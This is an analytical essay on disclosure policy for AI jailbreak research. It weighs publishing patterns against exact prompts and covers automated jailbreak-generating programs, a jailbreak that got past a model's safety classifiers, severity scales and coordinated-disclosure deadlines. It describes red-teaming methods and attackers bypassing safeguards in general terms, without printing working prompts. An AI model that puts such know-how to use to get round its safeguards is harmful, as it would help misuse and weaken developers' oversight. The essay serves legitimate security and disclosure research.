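*The Evaluator's Dilemma* defends a version of premise 1. A well-funded attacker could probably find the same weakness independently, so publishing it helps them little. Many other people lack the skill or patience to find a jailbreak, check that it works and adapt it to a particular model. A tested prompt with a known success rate saves them nearly all of that work, while a statement such as "models handle this kind of request badly" saves them hardly any.

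Six days later, Failure-First reversed premises 1 and 2 in its report on automated attack research. It argued that attackers need only a direction to search in, while defenders need complete information about which attacks work, on which models and how often. But later in the same report, it recommended withholding the prompts because defenders don't need their exact wording.

The two accounts of attackers can be reconciled because they describe different people. Someone who already knows how to build jailbreaks can start from a hint, but someone who can only copy and paste needs the prompt. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and 20 of them are skilled. Publishing the prompts would help all of them, whereas publishing only the pattern would help just the 20. Premise 1 would then be true of the great majority of attackers.

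It may not be true of most of the harm. If the 20 include a group capable of building a weapon and the other 980 mostly want to write abusive messages, the pattern could be the more dangerous thing to publish. But people who can carry out a serious attack aren't necessarily good at jailbreaking. A competent chemist may write poor prompts, and a working prompt would help that chemist a great deal. So premise 1 is strongest when dangerous people are bad at jailbreaking, and nobody in this debate has measured how often they are.

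The details also usually become less valuable over time. Failure-First reports that well-known jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which once worked often, had a 0% success rate on newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general idea behind them was still useful for understanding how models fail. This matches what Timm and colleagues reported about copied prompts. An attacker therefore gains most from a prompt just after its release, and by the following year the pattern may be more valuable. Old copies of open-weight models are an exception because they never receive the newer safeguards, so old prompts keep working on them.

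Direct evidence of misuse would be more conclusive than these arguments, but Failure-First knows of no case in which someone used its publications to attack a real system. This is weak evidence that its publications are safe, because the project is small, it withholds its prompts, and attackers have no reason to say where they got an idea.

### Can attackers rebuild the details from the pattern?

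Premise 3 has a famous test case in biology, in which a US biosecurity advisory board took the "patterns, not exploits" approach to research on a virus. In late 2011 the board reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The researchers had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that the board advised the journals to publish the papers without certain details, because these could directly help someone misuse the research.

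In 2012 the board changed its mind and supported full publication of revised versions because it had concluded that the work was less dangerous than it first appeared. There was also no good way to send the withheld details to the people who needed them, as a board member describes in *One Study, Two Paths*, so premise 4 had failed.

*Restricted Science* argues that fears that someone would copy the experiments were exaggerated from the start. Laboratory science depends on skills that take years of practice and can't easily be passed on in an article. On this view, even an attacker with the complete papers would have been far from making a working virus.

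Jailbreaks have no comparable barrier. Copying a prompt takes no laboratory skill, and someone with only a hint can try a guess, see the answer within seconds and try again. The case for withholding prompts is therefore stronger than the case for censoring the flu papers, because a published prompt is much closer to being ready to use. But premise 3 is weaker for jailbreaks, because readers can work out the missing details far more easily.

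How much easier depends on how much the publication reveals. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) automatically rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, with success rates that were on average only 0.26 percentage points above those in the original papers. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average, but the typical gap was still only 5.7 points. Premise 3 therefore looks false for papers that explain a method in full, even if they leave out the prompts.

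Fang and colleagues worked from complete papers, and for 22 of the 30 jailbreaks they also had the original authors' code, so their result doesn't show that anyone can rebuild a jailbreak from a pattern alone. The eight without code are a better test of what withholding code achieves, but those papers still described the method in full. A one-paragraph statement that a type of weakness exists would give a program much less information.

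For that case, Failure-First offers only an estimate that withholding its own prompts would delay an attacker by days to weeks, the time needed to build and run a similar search program. The estimate covers variations on public techniques, for which an attacker has plenty of examples to start from. A new kind of weakness could take longer. Starting from known jailbreaks, the project's own search program found none of the six new families of attack that the project had identified separately. But nobody had given the program those patterns to look for, so its failure shows that patterns can be hard to discover. It doesn't show how hard they are to use once published.

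A direct test would compare how long two groups of testers took to produce a working jailbreak, one given only the published pattern and the other also given the method. The testers would need a closed setting, and the organisers would have to handle any new prompts as carefully as the originals. None of the evidence so far comes from such a test. That evidence counts strongly against relying on premise 3 once a full method is public, but the premise remains plausible when only a short structural account is published.

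### When the description is already the exploit

For some weaknesses, premise 3 fails because describing the pattern gives away the exploit, so nobody has to rebuild it. If a padlock opens when someone pulls it while turning the key backwards, a locksmith can't explain the fault without telling thieves how to use it. She could say only that the padlock is unsafe, which would let owners replace it but give other manufacturers no idea what to check in their own designs.

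The finding that scores 10 seems to be a case of this kind, if its reproducibility rating is right. Failure-First admits in its discussion of the charter that the line between structural and operational knowledge "is not always clean". For example, explaining why a class of attack is hard to detect also tells attackers where to focus.

The researcher can instead publish a vaguer description, such as one that names the systems at risk and the precautions users should take without explaining the cause. Customers deciding whether to keep using a chatbot don't need more than that. The developer still needs the full explanation and can get it privately. Other developers are harder to help, because the researcher may not know which of them have the same problem, and a message to dozens of companies is difficult to keep secret.

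A practical check is to give the proposed public text to a capable colleague who hasn't seen the research and ask them to build a working jailbreak in an afternoon. If the colleague succeeds, calling the text a pattern doesn't make it safe to publish.

### Programs that produce jailbreaks

Deciding whether to release a program that produces jailbreaks is different from deciding whether to release a fixed set of prompts. A developer who learns of 39 dangerous prompts can try to block them all, but someone with the program can then run it again to get more. The program may still work after developers have blocked its earlier prompts.

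Failure-First calls this its hardest ethical question, and it has such a program. In its first run, the program began with 10 known jailbreaks and ended with 49, after trying variations on two language models. Failure-First's *Ethics of Autonomous Red-Teaming* scores the code, the prompts it produced and the general idea separately:

| What the project could publish | S + R + T + D | Total |
|---|---|---|
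| The program's code | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 8 |
| The prompts it produced | 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 | 10 |
| A general account of the idea | 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 | 7 |

The general account scores only one point less than the code. It loses two points for being less specific and harder to act on, but gains one for target scope because a general idea applies to more systems than a particular program does. The D-Score thus penalises a description for being general, even though the rule is to keep descriptions general.

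The score of 7 means that developers should have heard about the idea before the public did. But the project published a blog post about it on 23 March 2026, before finishing the ethics report or applying its written rule and score, and the program had no process for notifying the companies whose models it tested. The ethics report says the post's content was appropriate but the analysis should have come first.

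The prompts may also be less dangerous than their score of 10 suggests. The program measured success by looking for key phrases, a method that Failure-First says has exaggerated success rates by a factor of 2 to 12, so many of the prompts it kept may not work. If a team can't tell which of its prompts work, it doesn't know what it is withholding and can't give developers a reliable list.

The project withheld the code, starting prompts and scoring system, but published what it had learned about the program's abilities and limits. *AVISE* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues that researchers should keep publishing such tools because otherwise security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones.

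The argument works against a complete ban on sharing, but not against giving tools only to developers and trusted testers, who would then have them too. To justify public release, a defender of *AVISE* needs to challenge premise 4 by showing that many legitimate users couldn't get access privately. Small companies and independent researchers may well be unable to. *AVISE* also recommends that its users report flaws to developers before publishing them. That is good advice for honest users, but anyone who downloads the tool to cause harm can ignore it.

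Researchers can reduce the risk through design as well as secrecy. Failure-First recommends that such programs start only from jailbreaks that are already public, record only whether a model refused or complied, and never search for the most harmful answer. These limits protect best against accidents and leaks of the program's output. They do little against a capable attacker who has the code and can remove them.

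### What it is worth to slow an attacker down

Defenders of the rule can argue that withholding the details is useful even if a determined attacker can rebuild them in a few weeks, because a safeguard doesn't have to be unbeatable to help. Most front-door locks won't stop a professional burglar, but they stop people who would have walked in through an open door. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak different models rest on the same logic.

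*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) supports the reply. It argues that because attackers and defenders have unequal resources, research that reduces the resources needed for an attack can be alarming even if it contains no new science. If that reduction does harm, then keeping attacks resource-intensive does some good.

The benefit of withholding a working prompt depends on how many people would give up rather than rebuild it. To take invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people would misuse the prompt, and the time they are willing to spend getting it is spread evenly from nothing to 100 hours. If rebuilding it takes 20 hours, 200 of them give up. If better software cuts the work to one hour, only 10 do. Automated reconstruction therefore threatens the rule, because it reduces the benefit of withholding prompts even when it reveals nothing new and nobody leaks one.

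Withholding the prompt still delays the people who persist, which matters if the developer is repairing the model in the meantime. Suppose an attacker needs 14 days to rebuild a jailbreak. If the developer repairs the model in 10 days, the rebuilt jailbreak won't work. If the repair takes 90 days, the attacker can use the jailbreak for 76 days instead of 90, so withholding the prompt removes only about 16% of the exposure. According to Failure-First, some repairs will probably take months, because a developer may need to retrain the model and can't be sure that training against particular prompts will stop related ones.

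Harassment, fraud and encouragement of self-harm can ruin lives, and the people responsible often act on impulse or look for the easiest target. For them, 20 hours of tedious work is a real obstacle, even on an open-weight model that nobody will ever patch. A critic can object that the rule deters the wrong people, since those who give up after an hour were probably never going to do anything terrible. That is likely true only of the very worst harms, which take long planning.

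## How much harm a publication adds

Keeping a prompt secret can prevent only the harm that publishing it would cause. If everyone who wants to misuse a model already has a prompt that works, secrecy protects nobody and makes the research harder to check. The quantity to estimate is therefore added harm, the harm a publication makes possible beyond what attackers could already do.

Estimating the harm a publication adds means comparing possible futures, only one of which will happen. As an invented example, suppose 200 people want to misuse a chatbot and 120 of them already have a working jailbreak. A researcher then finds the same jailbreak. If she publishes it, 30 of the other 80 will get it to work, bringing the total to 150. The developer would need 90 days to find and fix the weakness without help, but only 10 days once somebody has pointed it out. Multiplying the number of people with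 a working jailbreak by the number of days until the fix gives a crude measure of exposure.

| What the researcher does | People with a working jailbreak | Days until the repair | Person-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 120 | 90 | 10,800 |
| Publishes the prompt | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Tells only the developer | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |

Publishing reduces exposure by 9,300 person-days compared with silence, but increases it by 300 compared with a private report. Defenders and critics of the publication can therefore correctly cite opposite effects, depending on which comparison they make. If nobody can repair the model, as with open-weight copies, publishing instead raises exposure over the same 90 days from 10,800 to 13,500 person-days compared with silence, and the gap keeps growing afterwards.

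### When attackers already know

A researcher who wants to publish may argue that attackers already know the jailbreak. In the example, 120 of the 200 people do. The more people already know it, the less harm publication adds and the more urgent the repair becomes.

But "already known" can mean that the information is public somewhere, or that the people who would misuse it have it in a form they can use. Public information can still be hard to turn into a usable attack. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers built all their attacks from a list of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Combining these into a working universal jailbreak cost about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the testers had spent more than $14,200 on the same search against Claude Fable 5 without finding one.

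Those prices roughly indicate how much money a publication would save an attacker. Posting a finished universal jailbreak for Gemini would save an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and experience about $278. Posting one for Fable 5 would save the same attacker more than $14,200, although the jailbreak might use only publicly available techniques. An attacker without those tools would save more in both cases, and a beginner might never have found a jailbreak, however much they spent.

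Some publications add almost no harm. The think tank CNAS (2026) explained universal jailbreaks using the example of "Do Anything Now", which had circulated since the early days of ChatGPT, so anyone likely to abuse it had already had years to find it.

Researchers take much of their vocabulary for this problem from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper separates data hazards, where specific details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus are dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. A tested jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, and a description of the general pattern behind it can be an idea hazard.

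Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to something increases the risk even though it is already known. An attacker usually has many possible methods and doesn't know which are worth trying. A well-publicised paper that picks out the best of 60 public techniques helps that attacker, even if it contains no new technique. This weakens the defence that attackers already know the techniques, but it doesn't settle whether to publish, because almost any warning also draws attention. Bostrom's categories describe how information can do harm, but they don't measure how much good the same information does.

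In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe consider whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. They also ask whether attackers can understand and apply it, and whether defenders can respond. A publication is most dangerous when attackers would not otherwise have had the knowledge and can easily use it, and defenders have no remedy.

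Shevlane and Dafoe's main complaint was that AI researchers had borrowed the conclusions of software security without checking that the same conditions applied. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the maker can write a patch and users can install it. They argued that nobody should assume that publishing AI research generally favours defenders too.

Jailbreaks of hosted models seem closer to the software case than much other AI research does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But a fix may cover only one technique, and Failure-First expects some repairs to take months. The answer to the second question is more worrying, because a published prompt takes little skill to use and the model itself can supply much of the expertise needed for the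 crime.

### What is known about criminals

The most direct way to measure added harm would be to watch what criminals do after a jailbreak comes out. AI developers see some of this because they can read suspicious conversations on their own systems. Several publish reports on the accounts they shut down.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group addressed this question most directly in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025. Google found that people had copied publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini, added a request for something like malware, and failed. So some attackers use published jailbreaks, as defenders of secrecy fear, but Google's defences stopped the attempts it saw. This is weaker evidence that published jailbreaks are harmless, because Google was reporting on its own product and a company is more likely to notice a clumsy failure than a success.

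More capable attackers may not need a publication. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The company did not trace the jailbreak to any published work.

The largest of these studies covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small difference suggests that AI lets unskilled people attempt work they once couldn't do, which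 bears on Shevlane and Dafoe's second question.

But the study describes what attackers did with Claude and doesn't measure how many needed a jailbreak or where they got it. Anthropic also included only banned accounts for which it had enough detail, so the 832 accounts exclude any attacker whose jailbreak worked well enough to escape notice. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This may be because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic got better at catching and documenting the dangerous ones.

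Developers could find out more by searching their logs for near copies of a published prompt in the weeks before and after publication, and checking how often these produced a harmful answer. If two accounts had used a similar prompt beforehand and 200 did afterwards, publication would be the obvious explanation. This search would still miss people running open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can see the conversations.

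### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Because there is so little evidence about criminals, people have to judge added harm by what a jailbreak gets a model to do. In June 2026, a disagreement over such a judgment led to two Anthropic models going offline worldwide.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that, by the company's account, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. The public got Fable 5, which has classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set these to block many requests that were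 probably harmless, so a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only those requests.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the filter. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report alarmed the Trump administration, according to CyberScoop, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

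The government never explained its technical reasoning in much detail. It cited national security, but Anthropic complained in a statement that evening, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that the letter gave no specifics. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. The White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and Fable would return to general release. Export controls were an odd tool, since the order as written would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak.

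Anthropic replied that the jailbreak added no harm, because an attacker could get the same results without jailbreaking Fable 5. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

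Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so the views of outsiders matter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she wasn't paid for it. In comments that Willison collected, she said the model had worked as intended. She considered the requests ordinary defensive work and thought Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to fulfil them without making it worse at protecting software. She also argued that the controls were hurting American cyber defence by taking the models away from the people who used them to find and repair flaws.

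Anthropic and Moussouris have the stronger argument about what the jailbreak had produced. But the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were, as Anthropic had said, minor and previously known. Since weaker models could find them too, the demonstration alone couldn't show whether the technique would also unlock the abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had. Anthropic concluded after two weeks of review that it didn't, but officials had no such review on 12 June. A brief pause was therefore easier to defend than the belief that the jailbreak had already done something dangerous.

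The government allowed Mythos 5 to return on 26 June for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

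Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. If it wrongly blocked one extra request in 200, a million coding requests would bring 5,000 extra interruptions.

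Those interruptions may provide little protection. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities, and the classifier only intercepts the request. It then passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak added no harm, blocking it can't have prevented much harm.

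### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

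An assessor rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds the ratings to find its level. The last column below shows how publishing the technique affects each rating.

| Axis | Low rating | High rating | Effect of publishing the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences | None |
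| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | None |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | None for a description; attack code could raise it |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Rises to the maximum |

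Assessors rate capability gain first. If the rating is zero, they stop scoring and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but never lower. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, when nobody can fix the weakness soon, or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other known problems.

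Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an attack example found in common tutorials gets CJS-0. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably get CJS-0 too, since weaker models could match everything it produced.

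### Log4Shell and the effect of publishing

Anthropic's most useful example concerns Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a component of a great many Java programs. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that it let hackers run virtually any code they wanted on an affected system.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before anyone else. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it at the time, so the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

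If the person with the jailbreak in 2021 had told only the developer, the jailbreak's discoverability rating would have been zero. Posting the prompt online would have raised that rating to the maximum without changing the other three, and the higher total might have reached a higher level. Publishing only the pattern would probably have put the rating somewhere in between, because readers would still have had to work out a prompt. Posting today's jailbreak would not change the result, because the scoring stops before anyone rates discoverability.

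The attacks that followed the real disclosure of Log4Shell suggest why discoverability should count toward the total. The security company Check Point counted about 40,000 attempts to exploit the flaw in the first 12 hours and 830,000 within three days, according to ITPro's *Log4Shell*. The initial pace would have produced 240,000 in three days, so the attacks sped up as the news spread. Many of these attempts must have failed, and they used a software flaw rather than a jailbreak. But they show that attackers can act on public information within hours.

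The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released its own version of the scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four very similar ratings, each from 0 to 3. A jailbreak might rate 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 2 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery, because finding it takes specialised infrastructure, which gives a total of 7 out of 12. Once anyone can look the technique up, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 10, even though the model's answers haven't changed. The Forum is taking comments on this first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

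### Scores that leave out existing tools

Many scores don't compare a jailbreak with what attackers already have. Failure-First's D-Score is one, and another comes from 0DIN, a programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI models. As 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains, its score depends on the share of vendors affected (V), the share of models affected (M), the share of subjects to which the jailbreak can be adapted (R), and how fully the answers meet the request (F):

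Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects, and gives answers of 80% quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

A jailbreak that works perfectly on every model and subject would score 10 on 0DIN's formula even if it yielded only what a library book contains. A second jailbreak that works on one model from one vendor and can't be adapted to other subjects would score 3.65 (V = 0.2, M = 0.1, R = 0 and F = 1), even if it gave complete attack instructions that no other tool can provide. On Anthropic's scale, the first would be CJS-0, and the second could be serious enough for assessors to raise its level. 0DIN's formula measures reasonably well how effective a jailbreak is, which a developer may well want to know, but a high score is not evidence that publishing the jailbreak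 would add harm.

The same confusion can arise with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, draws lessons for scoring jailbreaks from CVSS and similar systems. IBM lists Log4Shell with a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, because the flaw is just as destructive on any computer that still has it. Anthropic can rate a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today as CJS-0 because its rating measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do.

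### Who chooses the baseline

Developers wrote both jailbreak scales, and they have an interest in the results. Anthropic published its draft about three weeks after a jailbreak had led the government to impose export controls on two of its models. The draft contains a rule that would probably have classed that jailbreak as informational. The rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little damage. But a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models also chooses which existing tools to compare them with, and a choice that favors the developer can reduce a serious finding's score to zero.

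Comparisons between a jailbroken model and a weak one are easy to get wrong. A weak model may spot a flaw when shown only the ten lines of code that contain it, but miss it when given the whole program. If the jailbroken model had to search the program and the weak model saw only those ten lines, matching answers don't show equal ability. An outside assessor would need to know exactly what each model received and how many attempts it had.

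An estimate of added harm also depends on whose existing tools the jailbreak is compared with. Anthropic gives its highest rating for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, and asks whether the output is useful to experts as well as novices. A jailbreak might let 5,000 beginners do what a few hundred experts could already do. It wouldn't help the experts, but it could add a lot of crime. Mitchell notes that a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack takes, and this would cover the beginners' jailbreak if assessors applied it that way. The scale covers only cyber attacks, so it doesn't help assess a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions or abusive messages.

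The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examines an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyber exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they say that CAISI had published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities less than two weeks earlier.

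Once criminals can download a model like that, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 do the same work adds less than it would have in June. Its rating for capability gain should fall, perhaps to zero, even though the world has become more dangerous. The scale is designed to measure what one more jailbreak would add, so a low score doesn't mean that the total risk is low.

Researchers can move the baseline too. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work, and ten successive papers each cut the remaining time by a tenth. Each author can truthfully say that the paper made only a small difference, but after the tenth, the attack takes 100 × 0.9^10, or about 35 hours. An author who compares a paper only with what came out the week before will miss most of this reduction, so a field that judges papers by the harm they add also needs someone to track the total.

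## Telling the developer before the public

A private report gives a developer a chance to fix a weakness before attackers hear about it. It also leaves the researcher waiting for a company that may be slow or never reply. People who find flaws in ordinary software have had this problem for decades, and most proposals for handling jailbreaks borrow from their experience.

### How software researchers choose a date

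In full disclosure, the researcher publishes every detail at once, often with working attack code. Users can protect themselves immediately and the vendor (the company that makes the product) has to fix the flaw quickly, but attackers can also exploit it immediately. Researchers often do this out of frustration. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, people who see no responsible way to get a flaw published tend to release it themselves to force the vendor to act.

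In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a delay, called an embargo. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions, which the people involved keep asking until no one else needs to be told and no action remains: "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?"

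In the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor decided when the embargo ended. Researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, had worked this way for over a decade before Google formed the team. Project Zero (2019) recalled that vendors took more than six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some. A vendor that thinks only the researcher knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry.

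Project Zero therefore adopted fixed deadlines. It tells the vendor at the start when it will publish, and keeps to that date even if there is no fix. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days and, if they met the deadline, waited another 30 so that users could install the fix. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule on 13 November 2026, under which only the date of the report matters. Three days later Anthropic, which uses Claude to find flaws in other companies' software, shortened its deadlines too (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*).

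| Who reports the flaw | Days from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw; later if the repair needs a hard change, such as a new technical standard |
| Project Zero | 90 at present, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | Flaws that attackers are using or others have published; a vendor's request to publish; rare extensions |
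| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 for serious flaws, 45 for the rest | 7 if attackers are using the flaw; a negotiated date for software that is hard to update |

Deadlines seem to work. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within Project Zero's 90-day deadline and another 238 within a two-week grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a repair. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years. Project Zero was judging its own policy, and vendors may have had other reasons to speed up. It also concedes that some vendors handled its reports first, at the expense of everyone else's. But the contrast with the earlier decade is good evidence that vendors move faster when they don't control the publication date.

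The new deadlines are shorter because flaws don't stay secret as long. Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find the same flaws as researchers and work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Another researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute the Linux operating system. Within hours, other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it, and no distributor had a fix ready.

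A shorter deadline helps only if the vendor can work faster. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that the people who maintain software will "burn out and give up". Vendors made a similar point to Project Zero, so it is shortening its deadline in steps. If a vendor needs at least 45 days to fix a flaw, a 30-day deadline exposes its users for 15 days without getting them the patch any sooner.

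### Where jailbreaks fit the software rules

All these approaches work best when one vendor is responsible for a flaw, can fix it, and can say when the fix is complete. Full disclosure needs a vendor to pressure. Coordinated disclosure also needs an event to end the embargo, and the obvious one is a completed fix. A deadline ends the embargo on a set date, but people accept it because the fix usually arrives first.

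Telling the developer first can work better for a jailbreak of a model on the developer's own servers than for most software flaws, because a new filter protects every user at once. Attackers can't download the filter and take it apart, although they can keep sending it prompts to see what gets through. A developer could therefore need less time before publication than a software vendor. This approach is harder when several developers have the same weakness, when the fix is partial, or when people have already downloaded the model.

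#### Several developers at once

A universal jailbreak found in one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. Longpre and Appel (2025) complain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often tell only one developer. The weakness can also affect other products built on the same model, possibly dozens of them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

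Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If every company has an independent 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with four companies and 55% with forty. Project Zero declines by default to share its reports with third parties, such as organisations that use the affected product. It has seen this kind of sharing lead to leaks and slower repairs. CERT/CC will tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be safe.

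For jailbreaks, these policies conflict less than they seem to. Another developer whose model has the same weakness must fix its own model, so even Project Zero's reasoning gives a reason to tell it. The dozens of companies that have built products on the model mostly have to wait for the model's developer to fix it, so giving them the working prompt would add risk for little benefit.

The researcher still has to choose a publication date. Suppose three developers need 10, 30 and 120 days to repair their models. Publishing on day 30 leaves the third developer's users exposed for 90 days, while waiting for the third developer keeps the first developer's users uninformed for 110 days after their model was repaired. A common deadline prevents the slowest developer from setting the date for everyone, but leaves its users exposed until it finishes the repair.

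#### Repairs that only partly work

A software patch usually removes the faulty code, but developers often respond to a jailbreak by training a filter to recognise it, and some attempts can still get through. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, roughly what Anthropic claims for its new Fable 5 classifier, an attacker who sent 1,000 prompts would still succeed about ten times, unless the company noticed and closed the account. A variation on the jailbreak might succeed more often.

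It is unclear when a developer should count a jailbreak as fixed. Project Zero had the same difficulty with software and often exchanged several messages with a vendor before they agreed that a flaw was gone. Under its new policy, it will still check fixes, but the result no longer affects the publication date. This suits jailbreaks well because a researcher can promise to publish something after 60 days without having to decide whether a 99% repair is good enough.

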